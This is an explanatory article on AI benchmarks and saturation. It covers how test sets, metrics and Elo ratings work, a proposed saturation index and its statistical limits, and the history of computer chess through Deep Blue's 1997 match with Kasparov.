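# AI benchmark saturation and how capability milestones are perceived

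## Benchmarks, scores and milestones

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems over time. Much of the public evidence about how fast AI is improving comes from benchmarks. When the best systems all score close to the maximum, a benchmark can no longer separate them, and researchers call it saturated. People also track progress less formally, by remembering dates such as 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match. Some abilities have no famous date like this, even though researchers measured them on a public test year after year.

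### What a benchmark consists of

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem that states what the system has to predict, a dataset split into training and test sets, a metric that turns the system's answers into a number, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998. Each item is a small grey image of a single digit, labelled with the correct digit. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes the usual version, in which developers train their system on 60,000 images and test it on 10,000 others.

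The images are split into training and test sets because a system can memorise the answers to the items it trained on, so a perfect score on those would not show how well it reads new digits. The test score estimates how often the system would err on other images of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions that together are sufficient for this: the test items played no part in building the system, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. Even when these conditions hold, claims about handwriting in general, or about vision, need further argument, because the score only supports a claim about that kind of image.

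*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and metric that a community of researchers has adopted as its shared way of comparing methods. Many test sets are never adopted in this way.

### How shared test sets became the custom

Around 1960, several American laboratories were working on machines to read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. They then tested other researchers' methods on these characters. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but it got 19.6% of the characters right. Highleyman later offered to mail copies of the cards to anyone who would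 pay for copying and shipping, though he warned that the set was incomplete and not a proper standard. Bledsoe used the same data to fit his method to the characters of 40 writers and test it on those of the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first documented split into training and test data.

Benchmarking took time to become common in machine learning, and historical accounts differ on when it began. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, dates the reuse of datasets as benchmarks to the late 1980s. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s and describes them as dormant through the 1970s. Both can be right if the first describes a habit of the whole field and the second describes isolated cases.

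Money had a good deal to do with the revival. Funders had paid for grand promises in the 1960s and got little back, and by the mid-1980s many agencies were reluctant to fund any AI research. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, proposed, in effect, judging research by measurements instead of promises. A neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would prepare shared data and grade everyone on it. The first resulting dataset for speech recognition was TIMIT, 6,300 recorded utterances by 630 speakers, which came out as a prototype on CD-ROM in December 1988. *Datasets* quotes a later assessment by the linguist Kenneth Ward Church that the scheme was "glamour-and-deceit-proof", and that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. In 1987, David Aha, a doctoral student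 at the University of California, Irvine, had put a collection of small datasets online, where anyone could download them and compare results with earlier work.

The best-known example is ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million labelled photographs. An annual competition from 2010 to 2017 used a part of it with 1,000 categories and over a million images. Entrants received labelled training images and unlabelled test images, and sent their answers to a server for grading. Most benchmarks publish the test answers too. In statistical theory, that should have made them useless, since people can keep tuning a system to the same test. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the ranking of systems in the ImageNet years largely carried over from one dataset to another, although absolute scores did not, even between similar datasets. Benchmarks from that period were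 therefore better evidence that one method beat another than of how close either was to a particular goal.

### How the scores work

The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of test items that the system gets right. The error rate is the rest. A system that reads 9,987 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits correctly has an accuracy of 99.87%, which is about what current methods reach, and an error rate of 0.13%. In symbols, with N test items:

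error rate = (1/N) × Σ dᵢ, where dᵢ is 0 if answer i matches the key and 1 if it does not.

ImageNet photographs often contain several objects, but the answer key gives only one label for each photograph. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. The picture doesn't show which one the label names. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label. This is called top-5 scoring, while top-1 scoring counts only the guess in which the system has most confidence. A system that ranks "apple" first and "strawberry" second on that picture is wrong under top-1 and right under top-5. For top-5 scoring, dᵢ in the formula becomes the smallest of the five individual errors. Top-5 error can never be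 higher than top-1 error for the same system, so comparing one paper's top-5 figure with another's top-1 figure can suggest progress that did not happen. The organisers found that both measures ranked the entries in the same order.

Benchmark scores are easier to interpret when compared with the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing. Chance accuracy is 10% for recognizing ten digits and 25% for a multiple-choice test with four options. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, it is 0.1% for top-1 accuracy and 0.5% for top-5. An accuracy of 30% is therefore only slightly better than guessing on the multiple-choice test, but far better than guessing on ImageNet.

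A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test used for the models. For ImageNet, the usual figure is a top-5 error of 5.1%, which comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had this annotator practise on 500 images and then label 1,500 from the test set, with a list of all the categories and 13 sample pictures of each alongside. A second annotator, who practised on 100 images and labelled 258, had an error of 12.0%. Nearly half of these errors came from failing to notice that the right category was on the list. On 204 images that both had labelled, the error fell to 2.4% when an image counted as correct if either annotator got it right. GoogLeNet, which won the competition in 2014, had an error of 6.7% on the full test set, well below the second annotator's but above the first's. Much of the difference between the two annotators came from how long each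 had spent learning to tell dog breeds apart.

Chess needs a different kind of number, because there is no answer key, and how hard a game is depends on who sits opposite. The usual solution is the Elo rating, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. It gives each player a number such that the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent − own) / 400))

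In the Elo rating system, a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If a player rated 2500 faces one rated 2300, the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^((2300 − 2500) / 400)) = 1 / 1.316, or about 0.76. Over 100 games, that player is expected to score about 76 points, which could come from 76 wins and 24 losses or from 52 wins and 48 draws. After each game, a player's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a constant. The regulations of the International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) set this constant at 10 for anyone whose rating has ever reached 2400, so the stronger player gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat.

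FIDE takes the expected score from a printed table, in which a lead of 198 to 206 points corresponds to 0.76. An older page of its handbook, *Some comments on the Rating system*, calls the formula a close approximation to the table. At a lead of 400 points, the formula gives 0.91 and the table gives 0.92.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful. FIDE describes the scale as arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any predictions. Ratings also have no maximum, whereas accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

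### The state-of-the-art curve

The state of the art on a benchmark is the best published score at a given date, and a state-of-the-art curve plots it against time. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, an Electronic Frontier Foundation project by Eckersley and Nasser, collects dated results for many benchmarks, but most of these results did not set a new best score. For instance, all three of its MNIST results for 2008 are worse than the best of 2006. The MNIST curve below omits such results and starts with the top score on the benchmark's own leaderboard from February 1999.

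| Year | Best error rate so far | Digits misread out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.70% | 70 |
| 2002 | 0.56% | 56 |
| 2003 | 0.40% | 40 |
| 2006 | 0.39% | 39 |
| 2010 | 0.35% | 35 |
| 2012 | 0.23% | 23 |
| 2013 | 0.21% | 21 |

The curve moves in steps and can only improve, because it plots the best result so far. Different teams built the systems behind each step, so the curve shows the progress of the field rather than of any one system. The steps also vary greatly in importance. The 2006 record beat the 2003 record by one digit in ten thousand, which is too small to count as an advance in reading handwriting, but a list of state-of-the-art results includes it in the same way as the others.

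### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

Every system discussed so far is narrow, meaning its developers built it for one task. An ImageNet classifier only assigns photographs to 1,000 categories, and Deep Blue only played chess. For such systems, the benchmark is nearly the same as the task they were built for.

A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, can attempt almost any task a user describes in words, so a score on a single test reflects only a small part of what the model can do. Test makers respond by combining results from many tasks, but the resulting rankings are less stable than those of the ImageNet years. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the strongest ones. Keeping training and test data separate is also harder, because these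 models train on vast collections of web text and outsiders cannot tell whether that text included the test questions.

A benchmark with a broad name does not necessarily measure a broad ability. Raji and colleagues object that ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation, a set of English-language tasks) are finite collections that researchers assembled largely from what was convenient. They argue that no such collection can represent seeing or understanding in general.

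### From a score to a milestone

A milestone is a score, usually with a date, that people take as a sign that AI has gained a capability. Somebody has to choose the threshold that a score must reach to count as a milestone.

Sometimes people choose the threshold for a milestone in advance. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million to whoever could improve the accuracy of its recommendation software by 10%. A team passed that threshold on a recorded date in June 2009, though a 10% improvement made nothing in particular possible that a 9% improvement had not. Orr and Kang report that Netflix never used the winning system because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

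More often people use a human baseline as the threshold, and even then the date it was crossed can be unclear. In February 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on ImageNet, against a human figure of 5.1%, and claimed this was the first published instance of a machine surpassing people on that test. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, instead credits ResNet, which won the competition that December with 3.57%. Neither error rate is disputed, but the earlier claim looks weak because the human figure comes from 1,500 images and has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, several times the difference between the machine and human scores. The paper also said that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

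A benchmark can have a well-documented curve and a human baseline but still no agreed date for the milestone, while people with no interest in computers can recall the date of the 1997 chess match. The contrast is even sharper with CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 categories. Eckersley and Nasser list some three dozen results for it between 2012 and 2017, each with its day and month, yet hardly anyone could say when machines became good at it. Computer chess may have improved suddenly in 1997 while image classification improved gradually. But ratings and percentages also show progress differently, and people notice a champion losing in public more than a new entry on a leaderboard, whatever the underlying curves look like.

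## What it means for a benchmark to be saturated

People who call a benchmark saturated may mean that models have reached human level on it, that scores have run into a ceiling, or that the best models score too much alike to rank. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found no agreed definition and proposed one with two conditions:

1. The top models' scores are statistically alike, meaning that the differences between them could easily be due to chance.
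2. Those scores are close to the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score a perfect system could get. The ceiling lies below 100% if some of the recorded answers are wrong.

A benchmark that meets both conditions is saturated. If the top models are alike but well short of the ceiling, it is stagnated.

Under this definition, saturation depends on which models are being compared. A set of school arithmetic problems may be useless for ranking the strongest models of 2026 but still useful for ranking small models that run on a phone. Saturation also depends on the date, because a new model can break a tie.

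### Ties, ceilings and human baselines

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a faultless answer key, and the five best models all score 30%. Nobody can rank them by score, but each still gets 700 questions wrong, so the benchmark has stagnated. A benchmark may stagnate because the models all lack the same ability or because the test is faulty. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software. OpenAI reported that many of the tasks models most often fail have tests that reject working solutions.

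Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example in conference slides also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids.

If the five models all score 97% instead, the benchmark is saturated. A perfect model would still be distinguishable, since it would answer 30 more questions correctly. But with the usual allowance for chance, there is room for only about three successive detectable improvements, compared with about twenty from a score of 30%.

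Models can surpass human performance on a benchmark before it is saturated. Suppose people average 80% on the test and two models score 84% and 93%. Both beat the human baseline, but the test still clearly separates them, because a gap of 90 questions is far more than chance would explain. Similarly, the best error rate on ImageNet kept falling in 2015 after it had dropped below the human figure. Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition for this reason, and because good baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured.

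On some benchmarks, scores can keep rising past the human baseline. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter article from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, mentions PostTrainBench, which measures how effectively AI systems can improve other models through further training. An AI system could score above the human baseline by finding a better training method than people used.

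A saturated benchmark also differs from a solved task, since "solved" implies that a system can do the task dependably wherever it comes up. Saturation describes only how scores cluster on one set of questions. The article describes many classic reasoning benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding as saturated, yet its author has a favourite question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets wrong. The question is close to a trick, people get it wrong too, and the author doubts that such slips matter much in practice.

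A benchmark can also remain unsaturated after one model has nearly mastered it. If one model scores 99% and the next four score about 85%, the benchmark still separates the leader from the rest.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure how close the top scores are by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance could produce. A score on 1,000 questions is only an estimate, since another 1,000 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the standard formula √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions.

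Akhtar and colleagues use this formula but replace n with a smaller effective number, n_eff. With s₁ for the best score and s₅ for the fifth best, the calculation runs:

n_eff = n^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 and is normally 0.5

SE of the gap = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE of the gap

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap measured in standard errors. The saturation index, S, puts R on a scale from 0 to 1. Five identical scores give R = 0 and S = 1, and S falls towards 0 as the gap widens. Akhtar and colleagues sort S values into five bins, and the last column of the table below gives the bin boundaries in standard errors.

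| Level of saturation | S | Gap in standard errors (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | up to 0.32 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 |

They chose five models because using fewer makes the result unstable, and using more brings in older models that nobody would count as leading. They set α at 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full n, the largest benchmarks would have such small standard errors that they would rarely count as saturated.

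S depends heavily on the choice of α. If the best model scores 92% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%, then at α = 0.5, n_eff is √1,000, or about 31.6. The standard error of the gap is √((0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10)/31.6) = 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points. R is then 0.02/0.072 = 0.28, and S is about 0.93, which is in the "very high" bin.

With the same models and test, setting α = 1 raises n_eff to the full 1,000 and shrinks the standard error to 1.28 points. R rises to 1.56 and S falls to about 0.09, which is "low".

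Even at α = 1, a gap of 1.56 standard errors is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance and the one Akhtar and colleagues give for treating models as statistically alike. The top models are therefore still statistically indistinguishable on a benchmark with "low" saturation on the index.

The bins are much stricter than the significance test. If five equally able models were each tested on their own sample of questions, the gap between first and fifth would average about 1.6 ordinary standard errors, which corresponds to an S of about 0.07. The labels therefore make sense only with the enlarged standard errors that α = 0.5 produces.

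### How much uncertainty is realistic?

The simple formula can understate uncertainty. Reading tests, for example, often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for this in DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, made the standard error about three times as large. In effect, DROP has about 1,000 independent questions, far more than the 98 implied by setting α at 0.5.

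Leaderboards add further uncertainty, because developers test their models with different prompts and scoring rules. Akhtar and colleagues describe the value 0.5 as a balanced trade-off, but they did not base it on measurements of these effects.

Their paper works through five real benchmarks. MATH-500 contains 500 competition maths problems, LiveBench is a regularly updated mix of questions, LiveCodeBench tests programming, TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard academic questions. In the table, the values at α = 0.5 come from the paper, and those at α = 1 are derived from the same published figures.

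| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S at α = 0.5 | R at α = 1 | S at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.60 | 0.70 (high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 1.40 | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | 2.88 | under 0.01 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | 4.15 | under 0.01 (very low) |
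| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | 8.70 | under 0.01 (very low) |

Changing α hardly affects the order of the benchmarks, but it does change their labels. LiveCodeBench has "high" saturation at α = 0.5, although its first and fifth models are nearly three ordinary standard errors apart. Across their whole sample, Akhtar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between rankings at α = 0.5 and α = 1, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated.

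The calculation also does not account for the fact that models are usually tested on the same questions. It treats their mistakes as unrelated. If that were true in the example of 92% against 90%, the models would disagree on about 164 of the 1,000 questions, with the better one right on 92 of these and the other on 72. In practice, models tend to get the same questions wrong. If they disagreed on only 100 questions, split 60 to 40, the lead would still be 20 questions, but its standard error would fall from about 13 questions to 10. The lead would then be 2.0 standard errors, just enough to count as significant.

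This method is called a paired comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applied it to more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference was about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. By that rule of thumb, a two-point lead at 92% is about 2.3 standard errors. Some apparent ties may therefore come from comparing only total scores, which are usually all a leaderboard publishes.

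### The missing test for a ceiling

The index has a more basic gap in that it measures whether the top scores are alike, but not whether they are near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so the best model always counts as having reached it.

The index is 1 both for five hypothetical models tied at 30% and for five tied at 97%. If the scores spread out slightly, the stagnated benchmark, with scores near 30%, can even have the higher index. With 1,000 questions and α = 0.5, scores from 29.5% to 30.5% give an S of 0.99, while scores from 96.5% to 97.5% give 0.95. Chance affects scores more in the middle of the scale than near the top, so a one-point gap counts for less in the middle.

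LiveBench has the highest index of the five benchmarks in the table, at 0.99, but its top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like stagnation. They note that researchers rarely have reliable estimates of a benchmark's ceiling, which makes stagnation hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.

A tie well below 100% might still be a ceiling. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that some tasks have a permanent limit that no model can exceed, because the prompt does not contain enough information to settle the right answer. The proposed measure is:

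R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired answer Y before anyone sees the prompt X, and I(X;Y) is how much the prompt reduces that uncertainty. (R* is unrelated to the R in the saturation index.) An arithmetic problem fully determines its answer, so R* is 1. A request for a moving story leaves much uncertain because readers differ in what moves them. Majumdar divides the remaining uncertainty into a part that more information, such as a missing document, could remove and a part that nothing could remove because it depends on taste.

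Majumdar then applied Akhtar and colleagues' index to four kinds of benchmark. The maths benchmarks with high saturation all had nearly perfect top scores. Six of the seven writing benchmarks had high saturation, although most of the seven had top scores well below the maximum. Natural Questions and QuAC, two sets of more ambiguous questions, also had high saturation with top scores well below perfect.

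This pattern fits the theory, but it also fits stagnation, since current models may share a weakness at writing. The theoretical limit applies to information, not test scores, so it does not predict the score at which a writing benchmark should level off. The standard error formula is also a poor fit for writing, because Akhtar and colleagues designed it for accuracy and similar measures. They warn that scores awarded by a judge need their own estimates of uncertainty.

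### Results for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues started with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and usable leaderboards. They added others from widely cited papers and from searches for scarce types, such as multilingual tests. The final sample had 60 benchmarks, between 1 and 114 months old. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, size, language and how its questions were written.

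Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The count includes any benchmark whose leading models score alike, even stagnated ones such as LiveBench. It also depends on α. Raising α to 1 would lower the index for every benchmark whose top scores differ at all, so the count could only stay the same or fall.

Larger test sets had lower saturation. This makes sense because more questions allow finer distinctions, but the formula also produces some of the effect by itself. For two models scoring 92% and 90%, the index is 0.93 with 1,000 questions and 0.46 with 100,000. The result confirms that top scores on the largest benchmarks aren't close enough together to cancel this effect, but it doesn't show that adding questions to a benchmark would keep it useful for longer.

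The evidence linking a benchmark's age to saturation is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Of benchmarks released within the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over 60 months old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even with 20 benchmarks in each age group, the gap would be only two or three benchmarks.

Akhtar and colleagues put more weight on a regression, a statistical model that includes many properties at once, in which a benchmark's age and test size had the most consistent effects. They suggest that developers gradually tune their models to tests that stay the same. That is plausible, but benchmark designers also wrote the older tests with weaker models in mind. Separating these explanations would require measuring the same benchmarks repeatedly over time, rather than comparing different benchmarks at a single point.

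Benchmark makers often keep questions or answers secret to keep them out of models' training data. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so reclassifying one of them as saturated or unsaturated would change the private saturation rate by 25 percentage points. The study could have missed a large benefit, so it doesn't show that secrecy is ineffective.

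The conference website's abstract for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* also claims that expert-curated benchmarks resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones, which are written by large numbers of paid or volunteer contributors. The full paper qualifies this claim because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so age could explain at least part of the gap. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated at comparable ages, but in a sample of this size it is hard to separate the effects of how and when the questions were written.

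Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also newer, averaging 32.9 months old against 48.9, so age may explain the difference. Neither multiple-choice answers nor questions built from templates had a clear effect on saturation. Citation counts had no significant link with saturation once the researchers controlled for age.

### Changes since the study

Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as expert-curated benchmarks that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. This is no longer true of the original ARC-AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026)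 lists 98.5% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.

These four scores are within one point of each other and within three points of 100%. They come from different publications, so small differences between them mean little, but the original test now appears to meet both conditions for saturation. The study lists the original ARC-AGI from 2019 and its harder 2025 successor under one name, so the study's conclusion may be partly based on the newer version.

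The status of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, also changed quickly. Akhtar and colleagues recorded top-five scores between 82.9% and 87.7% on its Diamond subset. By May 2026, the Epoch AI article called GPQA "clearly saturated". Since Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, any fixed list of unsaturated benchmarks will soon need revision.

Updating such a list becomes harder once developers stop reporting scores on a benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores for MATH-500 or MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which several leading models had already passed 90%. A missing score doesn't prove saturation, because a developer may leave a test out to save money or to avoid an unflattering comparison.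 But when the newest models are missing, the five best scores on record belong to older models, and the index is out of date.

### Mastery or lost resolution

Saturation is good news when the test is valid, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and the models have mastered that ability. Researchers can then move on to something harder. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is neutral in itself. It becomes a problem when the scores converge for some other reason, because users may wrongly assume that the models are equally good or that they have mastered the ability.

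It is hard to tell whether the top models on MATH-500 have mastered this level of mathematics or were already familiar with the problems. The best five models in the study missed between four and nine of the 500 problems, but Akhtar and colleagues also recorded contamination as a known issue for the benchmark, so some models may have seen the problems or close copies during training. Testing the models on new problems of the same difficulty would help show which explanation is right. If they did equally well, mastery would be more likely, while a clear drop would suggest that familiarity had raised the original scores.

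In other cases the test has become too coarse to measure the differences that remain between models. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has only 164 problems. Wang calculated that for models scoring around 50%, a gap must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant in an ordinary comparison. A paired comparison lowers this to about 8 points. Asking each model every question several times and averaging the results reduces the randomness in its answers and lowers the threshold further, to between 2 and 4 points, so some ties can be broken without writing new questions.

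Averages can also hide important differences. Two models may both score 90% on a mixed maths test while one is weak at geometry and the other at probability, so the tied score is of little use to someone who needs help with geometry. Akhtar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for separate skills, along with the uncertainty of each score and the spread among the top models. They also want benchmark makers to decide in advance when to revise or retire a test.

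Saturation also matters outside research, because governments have started to use benchmarks in regulation. Akhtar and Reuel warn in their slides that fixed lists of benchmarks in official rules often become outdated as tests stop being informative. They consider saturation most harmful on benchmarks with known flaws, where high scores can give false confidence that a question about a model's abilities has been settled. In their study, 40 of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or contamination.

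## Chess before and after 1997

Machine progress in chess is measured in ratings, and those from before the 1980s are unreliable. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, starts with the Bernstein program of 1957, apparently the first that could play a complete game. A graph in Hans Moravec's book *Robot* puts a machine of that year at a rating of about 800, roughly a beginner's level. Moravec gives no source, and AI Impacts could not find one. A graph by L. Stephen Coles puts a machine above 1000 around 1950, about seven years before the Bernstein program. AI Impacts preferred Moravec's figure because he seemed more reliable.

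Better evidence begins in 1984 with the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which played programs against one another and published a rating list. Eckersley and Nasser recorded which program led the list at the end of each year, and the table shows a selection.

| Year | Leading program | Processor | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 4 MHz | 1631 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 36 MHz | 2138 |
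| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | 200 MHz | 2418 |
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14.0 | 1,200 MHz | 2709 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 1,200 MHz | 2935 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 2,400 MHz, four cores | 3238 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 2,400 MHz, four cores | 3241 |
| 2016 | Komodo 9.1 | 2,400 MHz, four cores | 3366 |

The top rating on this list rose at a similar rate before and after 1997, by about 60 points a year from 1984 to 1997 and about 54 a year over the next nine years. The big jump came in 2008, when it rose 303 points. A new version of Rybka came out that year, but the testers also moved to much faster computers, and the top rating then hardly changed for five years. The 226-point gain between 2001 and 2007 must have come mostly from better programming, because the leading programs in those years all ran on the same type of processor.

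Deep Blue was never on the Swedish list, which covered programs for ordinary computers. Eckersley and Nasser estimate its rating at 2725, about 300 points above the best desktop program of 1997. Desktop programs passed that rating in 2002. If the estimate is right, Deep Blue was about five years ahead of the trend in desktop programs, which continued to improve at the same rate.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

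A chess program of this kind looks ahead. It lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on until it reaches a depth limit. This produces a branching tree of positions. At the limit, an evaluation function gives each position a score, and the program works backwards from there, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself:

value(position) = the largest value of −value(position after m), over all legal moves m

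The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

With 35 legal moves in each position, a common rough figure, a program looking six moves ahead (three by each side) would have to score 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions. Most of them are irrelevant. If the program has already found a move that leaves it half a pawn ahead at worst, and the first reply it examines to another move wins the program's queen, the second move is already worse and the program can skip the other 34 replies. This technique, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the result of the search. If the program always examined the best moves first, it would need to score only 2 × 35³ − 1, or 85,749, positions. Real programs need more because they can only estimate which moves are best.

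Deep Blue ran this search on a supercomputer with 30 nodes, each with 16 special-purpose chess chips. The general-purpose processors searched the first few moves of the tree and passed deeper positions to the chips, which could generate moves, search and evaluate on their own. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). All 480 chips together could have searched about a billion positions per second, but the builders put the machine's average at 200 million. Splitting a pruned search among hundreds of processors is hard because one processor's result often determines what the others could have skipped.

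Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, says the team cared less about speed than about fitting a detailed evaluation function onto each chip. This function adds up points for features of a position, such as king safety and the pieces on the board (a bishop is normally worth three points). The team tried to include every feature that chess books discuss and added terms for the known weaknesses of computer play. According to a listener's account of one of his talks, Hsu said a single chip, slowed by a factor of five to ten, had beaten commercial programs 10–0. This suggests that Deep Blue's strength did not come from speed alone, although ten games are a small sample.

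Deep Blue used an opening book for the first moves of a game. Grandmasters had prepared one part of it to steer the game towards positions that suited the machine. Another part was generated automatically from a large collection of past games. Where that collection had too few games to be a reliable guide, Deep Blue added a random bonus to some moves to vary its play.

Hsu expected that better chips might soon let a desktop computer or a laptop beat the world champion. Ordinary processors and better software did this without special chips. The strongest program today is Stockfish, which is free and developed by volunteers. Pohl (2026), in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, runs it on a single processor thread, where it searches about 500,000 positions per second. That is about 1/400 of Deep Blue's average speed, though programs don't all count positions in the same way. Since 2020 Stockfish has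 scored positions with a small neural network, which has replaced the kind of hand-tuned function that Deep Blue used.

### The matches of 1996 and 1997

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the opening game, the first that a reigning world champion had lost to a computer under normal tournament conditions. He then won three games and drew two to take the match 4–2.

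A July 1997 magazine article, *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, puts the machine's speed in its first match against Kasparov at 100 million positions per second, about 33 million times his, assuming he considered about three per second. Kasparov won that match. IBM then upgraded the hardware and made it possible to adjust the evaluation function between games.

The rematch took place in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second. He drew the next three, although he had the better position at some point in each. With the score level, he lost the sixth game in 19 moves, and Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

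Six games are weak evidence of which player is stronger. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of scoring at least 3½ out of six. A player rated 100 points below the opponent would do so about one time in ten. Over the 1996 and 1997 matches, Kasparov scored 6½ points and Deep Blue 5½, though Deep Blue was stronger in 1997 than in 1996.

### When did machines overtake people?

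People cite the 1997 match as evidence that a machine had beaten the champion in a match, that machines had become stronger than the champion, and that no human could beat them any more. Only the first claim has an exact date, 11 May 1997.

It is much less clear whether Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov, and AI Impacts points out that winning the match does not show that it was. The rating of 2725 would make Deep Blue weaker than Kasparov, whose rating peaked at 2851, but the 2725 figure is not very reliable. Eckersley and Nasser took it from a Quora answer and give it a margin of 25 points either way. Establishing a margin that narrow would take at least around a hundred games, and Deep Blue played twelve against Kasparov.

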